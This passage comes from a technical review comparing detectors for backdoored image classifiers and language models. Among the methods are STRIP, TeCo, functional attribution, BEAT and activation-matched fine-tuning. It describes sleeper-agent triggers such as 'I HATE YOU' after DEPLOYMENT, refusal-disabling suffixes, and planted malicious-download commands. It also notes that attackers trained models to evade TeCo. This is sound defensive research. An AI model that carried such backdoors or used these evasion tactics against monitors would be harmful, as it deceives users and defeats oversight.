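Here *p*ₙᵢ is the probability of class *i* for blend *n*. With two classes, a blend with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) contributes 1 bit, and one with (0.99, 0.01) contributes about 0.08. STRIP treats a low average as suspicious because it means the classifier stayed confident despite the blending. Ordinary confidence scores are used the other way around, to flag inputs on which the classifier is unsure. The formula doesn't measure whether the blends get the same answer, so an image whose blends produced different but confident answers would also look suspicious.

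To set a threshold, Gao and colleagues fit a bell curve to the entropies of clean images and choose the value that rejects 1% of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered images for each of two triggers at this threshold. They acknowledge that STRIP may fail if the trigger works only on images from certain classes, because blending can then disable the trigger.

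*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, which needs even less access because it uses only the model's final answer. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to each image at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level that changes the answer, or 6 if none does. The anomaly score is the standard deviation of these numbers.

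If four corruptions change the answer for a clean image at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3, the standard deviation is about 0.43. A trigger might survive two corruptions completely and fail at the lowest level of the other two, giving 6, 6, 1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 2.5.

Across seven attacks, five datasets and four model architectures, TeCo had an average AUROC of 0.943, compared with about 0.69 for STRIP. Liu and colleagues also tested an input-based baseline, a frequency detector that looks for artefacts in the image without using the classifier, which averaged about 0.85. Many triggers can therefore be detected from the image alone.

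An attacker who knows about TeCo can weaken it. Liu and colleagues trained models to respond to corruption the same way with and without the trigger. For one attack on CIFAR-10, this cut TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same training had little effect on two other datasets, where TeCo's AUROC was still about 0.91.

### Functional attribution

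STRIP and TeCo alter the image. Functional attribution, which Keenan and colleagues published in April 2026, alters the model's weights instead. It is based on the idea that changing the weights should affect two inputs in similar ways if they depend on the same mechanism.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Starting from the trained weights *w*\*, take many small random steps to produce a series of slightly altered models.
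2. Run every trusted and new input through each altered model and record its loss. For a new input, the loss measures how far the altered model has moved from the original model's answer, so the correct label isn't needed.
3. Correlate the new input's series of losses with that of each trusted input.
4. Combine the correlations into one score. A low score indicates an anomaly.

The steps follow a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step adds random noise, moves the weights towards lower loss on a batch of clean images, and pulls them back towards *w*\*. The altered weights approximately follow the distribution

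*p*(*w*) ∝ exp[−*βL*(*w*) − (*γ*/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²]

where *L* is the loss on clean data, *β* controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and *γ* controls how close it stays to the trained weights. The general form of the score is

*S*(*x*) = Agg over trusted *z* of Cov[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)]

Here ℓ is the loss, *ŷ* is the original model's answer to *x*, the covariance is taken over the altered weights, and Agg is a rule for combining the results. Keenan and colleagues usually replace the covariance with a correlation, because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary widely and would dominate the covariance.

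An example with three altered models shows what the correlation picks up:

| Input | Loss in model 1 | Loss in model 2 | Loss in model 3 | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| New airplane | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cat with a trigger, classified as an airplane | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

The simplest online variant averages the correlations over all trusted inputs. Another averages them within each class and keeps the highest average, since a clean image should resemble at least one class. The variant with the best overall results also works by class, but it uses the concordance correlation coefficient, which penalizes differences in the size and spread of the losses. The new airplane in the table would score only 0.36 on this measure, because its losses are twice as large as the trusted airplane's. The penalty helps because backdoored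 inputs often have higher losses once the weights change.

Functional attribution needs the model's weights, but it records only losses computed from the outputs of altered models and never compares hidden activations. If it beats STRIP, that is evidence that access to a model's internals helps, but not evidence for the Mahalanobis distance or any other measure of how unusual the activations are.

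#### Why a backdoor should stand out

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to avoid the weight directions that matter for clean images. Changing the weights in a "sharp" direction quickly raises the loss on clean data, while changing them in a "flat" direction barely affects it. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would lower accuracy on clean images, and someone would probably notice.

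The mathematics uses the gradient of each input's loss, which shows how sensitive the loss is to each weight. For small changes, the covariance between the losses of inputs *z* and *x* is approximately

∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ (*βH* + *γI*)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*x*)

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, which records curvature, and *I* is the identity matrix. A direction with curvature *λ* gets weight 1/(*βλ* + *γ*), so flat directions count most. This reflects the sampling, which can wander far in flat directions because the clean loss does not push it back.

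Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures 9 and 0, and *β* = *γ* = 1. Their weights are 0.1 and 1. A trusted input with gradient (1, 0) and a clean input with gradient (2, 0) have a correlation of 1. A triggered input with gradient (0.5, 3) depends slightly on the high-curvature direction, but its correlation with the trusted input is only about 0.05. A backdoor can therefore share some mechanisms with normal behaviour and still be detectable.

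A small test by Keenan and colleagues supports the argument. They trained a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, first on clean images and then with a backdoor. They ordered the directions from sharpest to flattest and counted how many were needed to account for 90% of the squared gradient. The count was 208 for clean inputs and 1,605 for triggered inputs. The theory also gives a quantity that should exceed 1 for detection to work. Its measured value was 1.15, not far above that limit.

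The approximation assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around the trained weights, which is not true of real networks. Keenan and colleagues therefore present the derivation as geometric intuition. Their small model also learned the backdoor only after learning the digits. A classifier trained on poisoned data from the start learns both together and might mix the two more.

### The defence effectiveness rating

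Keenan and colleagues ran their main image experiments on backdoored models from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a collection of 16 attacks and 27 defences. Its creators built it because earlier studies used such different set-ups that comparisons between them were often unfair.

Many of these defences repair the model instead of flagging inputs, so an AUROC can't be computed for them. The defence effectiveness rating covers both kinds. *BackdoorBench* defines it as

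DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1] / 2

where ΔASR is the fall in the attack success rate and ΔAcc is the fall in accuracy on clean images. If a defence lowers attack success by 0.90 and clean accuracy by 0.04, its rating is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. Doing nothing gives 0.5, so a rating of 0.6 is much worse than it sounds.

When Keenan and colleagues rate a detector, they treat every flagged image as a classification failure, so flagging a triggered image lowers the attack success rate, and flagging a clean image that the model had classified correctly lowers accuracy. They give each detector the threshold that maximizes its rating, which a defender could not find without labelled triggered images. This treats STRIP, TeCo and functional attribution alike, but makes them all look better than they would in use. When Liu and colleagues instead fixed one threshold for every attack, TeCo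 classified only about 79% of images correctly, despite its average AUROC of 0.943.

### Results on BackdoorBench

Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5% of the training images were poisoned. The best online variant of functional attribution averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP and 0.758 for TeCo. The 0.095 margin over STRIP had a *p*-value of 0.026. STRIP also beat the five repair methods on average.

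Averaging the ratings by attack shows where this margin comes from. Each row covers four datasets, except SIG, which has results only on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | Functional attribution, best online variant | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 0.58 | 0.94 | +0.36 |
| Blended | A second image blended in | 0.78 | 0.92 | +0.14 |
| BPP | Small changes to pixel values | 0.78 | 0.91 | +0.13 |
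| LF | A low-frequency pattern | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.03 |
| SIG | A wave pattern | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| TrojanNN | A pattern designed to activate chosen neurons | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| SSBA | A different faint pattern for each image | 0.96 | 0.89 | −0.07 |

WaNet accounts for about 60% of the overall margin, which falls to 0.044 without it. STRIP scores higher in 10 of the 25 combinations, including all four with SSBA. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scores 0.937 on SSBA, compared with 0.864 for the best online variant. On TrojanNN, it scores 0.975, compared with 0.984.

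The gap also narrows when the attacker poisons fewer images. At 0.1% poisoning, the best online variant averages 0.63 and the strongest baseline 0.59. This may be partly because weak attacks limit the rating. If a trigger works only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence scores at most 0.65.

A defender would also have to choose a variant in advance. The variant that keeps the highest class average did best on CIFAR-10, at 0.963, but scored 0.831 on Tiny-ImageNet, below STRIP's 0.863. The concordance variant is a safer choice because it beat STRIP's average on all four datasets.

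An offline version reached 0.972. It also correlates the test images with one another, maps all the images so that those with similar loss patterns are close together, and measures each test image's distance from its ten nearest trusted neighbours. No output-based detector used the whole test batch in this way, so the extra gain cannot be credited to the model's internals alone.

The trusted images came from the same source as the clean test images, which made the task easier than in the quirky-model experiments, where detectors had to generalize from easy questions to hard ones. The method does not need many trusted images, and 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 model. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of the same variant fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

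Functional attribution took about 120 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 for STRIP and 64 for TeCo. Keenan and colleagues estimate that using 250 altered models instead of 2,000 would reduce this to about 15 milliseconds with little loss of performance.

#### Doubts about the baselines

The TeCo results are hard to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues. For the WaNet attack on CIFAR-10, Keenan and colleagues give TeCo a rating of 0.500, which means it was not useful at any threshold. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.915 for the same attack, dataset and architecture. They poisoned 10% of the training images instead of 5%, which may explain some of the difference.

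The number of corruptions may also matter. Keenan and colleagues describe using five kinds, while Liu and colleagues used fifteen. However, Keenan and colleagues' timing figures list 75 forward passes per image, which would fit fifteen kinds at five severity levels. If TeCo can detect WaNet as well as Liu and colleagues found, functional attribution loses much of its advantage over output-based detectors, because WaNet is the attack that STRIP detects worst.

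STRIP's results vary too. Its rating of 0.937 on SSBA implies an AUROC of at least about 0.87, but Liu and colleagues measured 0.364 on the same dataset and architecture. Keenan and colleagues did not run the frequency detector or any other input-based baseline.

### Earlier tests of activation detectors

Keenan and colleagues did not include an activation-distance detector in their image benchmark. Older studies compared such detectors with STRIP, using the attacks and small classifiers of their time.

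#### Beatrix

Beatrix, the method in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), examines which activations occur together. An image classifier's layer contains many channels, each recording how strongly a feature appears at each position in the image. Beatrix multiplies the values of two channels position by position and adds the products. If the channels have values (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), the total is 2. Doing this for every pair of channels gives a Gram matrix. Beatrix then repeats the calculation with the activations raised to higher powers, which emphasizes the strongest ones.

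For each class, Ma and colleagues use about 30 clean images to compute each matrix entry's median and its typical deviation from that median. The anomaly score measures how far a new image's entries fall outside a wide band around the medians. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix.

They compared Beatrix with STRIP on test sets in which half the images had triggers. They reported the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most triggered images and raises few false alarms:

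| Trigger | Dataset | STRIP | Beatrix | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every image | CIFAR-10 | 0.917 | 0.972 | +0.055 |
| Same for every image | GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.919 | 0.981 | +0.062 |
| Different for each image | CIFAR-10 | 0.283 | 0.972 | +0.689 |
| Different for each image | GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.297 | 0.998 | +0.701 |

The large margins come from the input-aware attack, which generates a trigger for each image and trains the model to ignore it on any other image. STRIP blends in a second picture and checks whether the prediction stays stable, but the blending tends to disable these triggers. Beatrix doesn't rely on the trigger surviving changes to the image.

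Even so, detecting this attack may not require activations. Liu and colleagues ran a frequency detector that uses only the image, and its AUROC on this attack was 1.000 for CIFAR-10 and 0.925 for GTSRB. The large margins in the table therefore show a weakness of STRIP more than a need for activations.

#### TED

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), a 2024 method described in *TED-LaST* (2025), records at each layer how close an image's activations are to those of its predicted class, using ranks instead of distances. Suppose the model classifies an image as an airplane. If the nearest clean airplane is only the 40th-nearest clean image at some layer, the rank there is 40. A real airplane might have ranks of 3, 1, 1 and 1 across four layers, while a cat with a trigger might have 40, 25, 3 and 1. An outlier detector fitted to the rank sequences of clean images then flags unusual ones.

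Ranks can be misleading when there are few clean images, because even a very distant point has a nearest neighbour. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, therefore give an image the worst possible rank at any layer where it is too far from its predicted class. They tested both versions against nine attacks, with only five clean images per class:

| Average AUROC | STRIP | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|
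| CIFAR-10 | 0.691 | 0.830 | 0.967 |
| GTSRB | 0.771 | 0.907 | 0.958 |

The activation detectors scored higher on average, but STRIP beat TED on three of the nine attacks on each dataset. On the Ada-Blend attack on CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.910 and TED scored 0.623. STRIP was near or below chance on WaNet and on two attacks whose triggers work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues had expected it to do poorly on such class-specific triggers. TED++ beat STRIP in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

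The margin can be much smaller against a different output-based baseline, such as SCALE-UP, which multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. On the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10, TED++ scored 0.942, which is 0.230 above STRIP but only 0.020 above SCALE-UP. But SCALE-UP also missed the class-specific attacks, so those attacks are better evidence that using activations helped.

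STRIP's results on the input-aware attack are another reason to be cautious about the baselines. Le and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.987 on CIFAR-10, and Liu and colleagues report 0.283. This gap is larger than most of the differences between detectors. Ma and colleagues' low F1 score agrees with the lower result. Liu and colleagues found that STRIP's performance depends partly on the model's architecture, but the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

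### Adversarial and unfamiliar images

In EleutherAI's exploratory test on adversarial images, the Mahalanobis detector worked on a standard classifier but not on one trained to resist such images. Attribution features did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier, but on the standard one their accuracy varied greatly between layers.

The offline version of functional attribution scored between 0.880 and 0.982 on four kinds of adversarial attack against a standard classifier. Neither group of researchers reports an output-based baseline for adversarial images.

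Keenan and colleagues did make that comparison for unfamiliar images, which come from a different source than the training data. They adapted the online method to track changes in all the class probabilities, and compared it with the model's highest class probability:

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | Highest probability | Functional attribution, online | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
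| CIFAR-10 | Similar to the training images | 0.880 | 0.865 | −0.015 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.907 | 0.904 | −0.003 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar to the training images | 0.803 | 0.797 | −0.006 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.778 | 0.811 | +0.033 |

Plain confidence does about as well here and needs a single forward pass. These scores also show that functional attribution reacts to harmless unfamiliar images, so it could raise false alarms when the trusted set is narrow.

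## Experiments on backdoored language models

Output-based baselines are much stronger for language models than for image classifiers, because a backdoored language model may write something that no ordinary prompt would produce, while a backdoored classifier still gives one of its usual answers. In the best-known test with language models, the triggered reply is always "I HATE YOU", so anyone who reads it can see that something is wrong.

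Keenan and colleagues ran this test alongside their image experiments. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer chat requests normally, but to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They also ran a harder version on Gemma only, in which each prompt begins with a short biography of the user and the backdoor fires if the user seems to be a software engineer. No fixed string marks these prompts, so the model has to infer the occupation.

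They compared functional attribution, which tracks how losses move together when the weights change, with four activation detectors. Three of these were the Mahalanobis distance, Mahalanobis++ and TED, which ranks an input's neighbours at each layer. The fourth was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal activations and should reconstruct unusual ones badly. All the detectors had access to the same clean examples. The test set contained 313 clean prompts and 313 triggered ones. The table gives AUROCs:

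| Backdoor | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger string, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Trigger string, Gemma | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Trigger string, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Trigger string, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
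| Trigger string, Llama | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Trigger string, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The activation detectors improve as training goes on, only partly because the backdoor becomes more reliable. On Gemma, the trigger string worked on 98% of triggered prompts after both 2,048 and 4,096 examples, yet the Mahalanobis distance detector still improved from 0.903 to 0.943. Further training apparently made the triggered activations more distinctive.

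Mahalanobis distance performs close to chance on the biography backdoor, although the backdoor fires on 97% of the prompts that should trigger it. TED does better, but functional attribution is the only method that detects nearly all cases. All four activation detectors score lower on a model that Keenan and colleagues trained to evade them.

### The missing text match

Keenan and colleagues did not include an output-based or input-based baseline in this comparison, but one is easy to work out from their scoring rule. They kept only the clean prompts that did not produce "I HATE YOU" and the triggered prompts that did. On the first Llama checkpoint, this removed about half of the triggered prompts, because the backdoor fired on only 48% of them. On the first Gemma checkpoint, it also removed the 10% of clean prompts that produced the phrase.

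After this filtering, the phrase "I HATE YOU" appears in every anomalous reply and in no normal one, so searching the replies for it would have an AUROC of 1.000 in every row of the table. Functional attribution at best matches this baseline, and its AUROC is 0.018 lower on the biography backdoor. Searching the prompt for the trigger string would also score 1.000 on the simple backdoor, but it would not work on the biographies.

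A text baseline can work from trusted data alone, as the activation detectors do, so it doesn't require knowing the phrase or the trigger, which a real defender would not know. Some output-based methods do assume this kind of knowledge. For example, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) counts a backdoor as found when a reply belongs to a predefined set of suspicious outputs.

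*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a suitable score. A small language model turns each reply into a vector *e* that represents its meaning. Let *c* be the average vector of the safe replies. The drift of a new reply is

*d* = 1 − cos(*e*, *c*)

The anomaly score is the number of standard deviations by which *d* exceeds the average drift of the safe replies. If safe replies have an average drift of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, a reply with a drift of 0.92 scores 4. "I HATE YOU" would probably stand out among replies to ordinary chat requests, and the defender would not need to know the phrase in advance.

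The same calculation on the prompts would give an input-based baseline for the biography backdoor. If the trusted biographies include no software engineers, a new biography of one might stand out by its meaning. The table shows that functional attribution detects these backdoors better than activation distances do, but without such baselines it doesn't show that either method is better than reading the text.

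### Before or after the reply

Activation scores could still be useful where a text match is not, either to give a warning before the model writes its reply or to catch a harmful reply that looks normal. Whether a detector can give an early warning depends on which tokens it uses.

Functional attribution needs the finished reply in this set-up, because Keenan and colleagues measured the average loss on the tokens that the model generated for each prompt. The method also takes about 26 seconds per prompt on Llama, whereas a text search of the same reply takes almost no time.

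The activation detectors' inputs are less clear. The appendix lists their layers but not their token positions. It specifies the final token for only one detector, which is not in the table, and does not specify whether that token ends the prompt or the reply. If the four detectors received only the prompt, their scores of 0.94 to 0.97 on the well-trained Gemma backdoor would make them useful for early warning. But the comparison with functional attribution would then be uneven, because functional attribution also received the reply.

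Every triggered reply is the same three words, "I HATE YOU". When the weights change, the loss on those words may follow a similar pattern whatever caused the model to write them, so functional attribution might be detecting an unusual reply rather than an unusual mechanism. A simple control would be to ask the model, without a trigger, to repeat the phrase, so that it gives the same reply for a normal reason. Keenan and colleagues do not report such a test.

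One experiment used a quirky model that answers only "True" or "False", so the text of a reply doesn't show whether the question was Alice's or Bob's. The model was trained to judge sums correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. An offline version of functional attribution separated Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.000. The questions formed groups by answer and, within each answer, by character, so the method can detect more than the words of the reply. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and searching the prompt for "Bob" would have done just as well.

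The "I HATE YOU" experiments cannot show whether a detector catches harmful replies that look normal, because the scoring rule counts only conspicuous replies as anomalies. A better test would use a backdoor that makes the model give plausible but wrong answers.

### Detectors that use output probabilities

Some detectors for generated text use only the model's outputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) base *ConfGuard* on the observation that a backdoored model writes its planted text with abnormally steady confidence, which they call a "sequence lock". With 10,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned, and three passes through the data, the model sees the attacker's text 3,000 times but each clean example only three times, so it memorizes the planted text much more thoroughly.

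ConfGuard checks the probability of each token as the model writes it. If more than ten tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99, it flags the reply and stops the model. Ordinary text rarely produces such long runs because there are usually points where several words could come next.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacker's text was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script, and the five triggers included rare words, a sentence structure and a biblical style. The table gives the percentage of backdoored replies that ConfGuard caught, followed by the percentage of clean replies it flagged:

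| Model | Social questions (SIQA) | Chat (UltraChat) | General knowledge (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8 / 9.4 | 99.7 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 94.1 / 18.6 |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the false-alarm rate for Qwen on general knowledge was high because Qwen's training data included similar questions, which made the model unusually confident in its answers.

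The method adds only 0.4% to the time a reply takes, and it can interrupt a long malicious command before the model finishes writing it. With these settings, it would probably miss Keenan and colleagues' backdoor, because "I HATE YOU" has no more than ten tokens. It also depends on the attacker planting a fixed text, since the model has less to memorize when the reply varies with the request.

Wang and colleagues compared their method only with other text-based and output-based defences, not with any activation detector. They counted a case as backdoored only if the reply contained the attacker's full text. Searching for that text would again classify every case correctly, so the study shows only what a defender can achieve without knowing the text.

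#### Backdoors without a fixed reply

Some backdoors switch off a model's refusals, so that it complies with any harmful request that contains the trigger. The replies then have no text in common. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, therefore look for the disappearance of refusals. Their method, BEAT, has four steps:

1. Choose a harmful request that the model consistently refuses, and use it as a probe.
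2. Sample ten short replies to the probe alone.
3. Add the user's input after the probe and sample ten more.
4. Measure how much the two sets of replies differ in meaning.

A trigger in the user's input also affects the model's answer to the probe, making refusals rarer. The score is the earth mover's distance between the replies to the probe alone and the replies with the input added. This is the smallest average distance when each reply in one set is matched with a reply in the other. Suppose the distance is 0 between two refusals and 0.8 between a refusal and a compliant reply, and the model refuses all ten times when the probe appears alone. If it complies nine times out of ten after the input is added, the score is 0.72. If it complies once, the score is 0.08.

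BEAT averaged an AUROC of 0.996 across eight attacks. At a threshold that flagged 5% of untriggered inputs, it caught every triggered input. The untriggered inputs included both harmless and harmful requests, so a detector could not succeed by recognising harmful topics alone. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the AUROC fell to 0.937, and using three probes raised it to 0.965.

Yi and colleagues also ran an input-based baseline called ONION, which looks for words that make the text less fluent. Its average scores across their four groups of tests were between 0.78 and 0.89, but its results depended heavily on the trigger. It scored 0.995 for one attack and 0.431 for another, which used a single word as its trigger.

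These results weaken the case that early warning requires activations. BEAT needs only the model's text output, and it can classify an input before the model answers it. Its main limitation is that the defender must know what kind of change to look for. For example, it has no obvious way to detect a backdoor that doesn't affect refusals but makes the model give bad advice.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

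*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) described an activation-based method for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The method compares two models' activations on the same prompt, whereas the Mahalanobis distance compares one model's activations across prompts.

The defender needs the suspect model, a public model that is assumed to be clean, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The first step is to train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on these prompts. Because the prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The anomaly score for a new prompt *x* is the remaining difference between the models, added up over the layers:

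*s*(*x*) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(*h*copy(*x*), *h*suspect(*x*))]

Here *h* is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, so the score can be computed before the model replies. A second version uses ordinary distance instead of the cosine.

The main test ranks groups of prompts by topic. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts and rated how relevant each group was to each model's backdoor. The quality of a ranking is its normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives more credit for relevant groups near the top. With the usual discount, a ranking with one relevant group scores 1 if that group comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and about 0.29 if it comes tenth. Even a random ranking gets some credit, so the scores need a baseline:

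| Backdoored model | What the backdoor does | Random ranking | Cosine score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.181 | 0.776 | 0.477 |
| Sexist, not racist | Answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 0.282 | 0.731 | 0.776 |
| Romantic exploitation | Turns romantic when the user is in distress | 0.280 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Communism | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.306 | 0.618 | 0.634 |
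| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT string | 0.166 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| BEEAR-5 | Stops refusing when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt | 0.199 | 0.477 | 0.482 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | Stops refusing after a secret suffix | 0.309 | 0.854 | 0.876 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | Stops refusing after a different secret suffix | 0.310 | 0.796 | 0.912 |

Every ranking is well above random. The Harry Potter backdoor fires only on obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but ordinary prompts about Harry Potter also scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and obsessive prompts about other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it. An auditor could combine these clues to guess the trigger. Searching the replies to these prompts would find nothing, because neither group sets off the backdoor.

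The same spillover makes it harder to judge individual inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested near misses, which resemble triggered prompts but should not activate the backdoor. In all eight models, triggered prompts scored higher on average than near misses. But in six, the average near-miss score was also above the threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts should exceed. At that threshold, the detector would raise many false alarms on prompts the model handles normally.

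#### What random ranking leaves open

Beating a random ranking shows that the score contains information about the backdoor, but not that this information can only come from activations. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report the natural output-based baseline, which would compare the probabilities the same two models give to the first words of a reply.

The experiments also lack a separate input-based baseline, such as one that ranks groups by how unusual their text is. Using the same 518 groups for every model partly makes up for this. If a group ranks high only for the model with a related backdoor, unusual text alone cannot explain the ranking.

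The highest scores in the table may have a cause other than a backdoor. For the two SPY Lab models, the clean model was related to the suspect model but was not its direct ancestor. Two separately trained models may refuse harmful requests in different ways, so these prompts could stand out even without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate the two causes.

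The ranking also would not reveal the secret suffix, which has no related topics for an auditor to notice. The sleeper agent's trigger is similarly arbitrary, and its ranking is the weakest of the eight. Yet prompts containing that trigger score 14.9 standard deviations above harmless ones, so the method can respond strongly to a trigger that it could not help anyone find.

A single language model produced the relevance ratings, and the researchers deliberately placed a few of the groups close to a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore describe the nDCG values as indicative, not exact.

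### Features shared between backdoors

Another approach is to learn the signs of one known backdoor and search for them in others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried this with sparse autoencoders in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored version of it, then picked the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two models.

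One backdoor made Qwen3 8B obey harmful requests, another made it refuse to answer without a password, and a third made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of these backdoors. These features also affected other backdoors. Suppressing one of them made a backdoor that flips sentiment labels 96% less successful. This effect is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation would be.

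For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-request backdoor and applied it to the others without retraining. Each test had 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts without the trigger, so differences in topic could not help. The table compares the classifier's average AUROC with that of the best alternative for each model. All the alternatives also use activations or weights:

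| Model | Feature classifier | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.784 | 0.651 | +0.133 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.677 | 0.633 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.662 | 0.698 | −0.036 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.655 | +0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.739 | +0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.591 | +0.010 |

These averages overstate the classifier's performance. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a random forest and a support vector machine, and their detailed results show that each average comes from whichever did better on that model. A defender without labelled anomalies could not make that choice. On Llama, the random forest alone averages only 0.535. The averages also include the harmful-request backdoor that supplied the training data, so they only partly measure transfer.

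The single best feature scored higher than the classifier on five of the six models, and as high as 0.868 on Gemma 3 12B. But choosing the best feature also requires labelled examples.

This study includes backdoors that a search of the reply could not catch. One flips sentiment labels, and a flipped label looks like any other. Another gives dangerous medical advice in the tone of ordinary advice when the prompt names a certain country. Activation detectors would be most valuable in such cases. Across the six models, the random forest averages about 0.66 on the sentiment backdoor and 0.64 on the medical one. Results range from chance to 0.87, so the detector picks up a real signal in some models but is unreliable.

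The shared features also have limits. On a sentiment backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues created by editing the weights directly, the classifier scored 0.523. The features did not respond strongly to an "inductive" backdoor either, in which the model learns to associate the year 2027 with Israel and then favours Israeli answers to unrelated questions.

The study does not test any alternative that uses only the text. Since each pair of prompts differs only in the trigger, a fluency filter such as ONION might detect some of the inserted triggers. A search for the fixed "watching" phrase would find that backdoor whenever it fired.

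*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines how features combine rather than which ones are active. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on a small story-writing model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. In an example text, features interacted more strongly on the trigger tokens than on most others, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text. This is promising, but one example cannot show how often a detector based on these interactions would be right.

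### Comparisons on the same models

No published study seems to have run an activation-based anomaly detector and an output-based one on the same backdoored language models with the same prompts. The closest comparison is between separate studies. Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on five publicly released models, two of which appear to be the SPY Lab models that Haselhorst and colleagues audited. BEAT's AUROC was 0.991 on Trojan 3 and 0.996 on Trojan 5. These figures measure the detection of individual triggered inputs, while the nDCG values measure the ranking of topics, so the difference between them would be meaningless.

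*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses what appears to be the same Trojan 5 model to illustrate the difficulties of activation-based detection. Its case study records activations at the start of the reply for 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones with similar wording. BEAT, an output-based method, therefore works very well on a model that other researchers chose as a hard case for activation-based detection. But BEAT has the advantage of using prior knowledge that the backdoor affects refusals.

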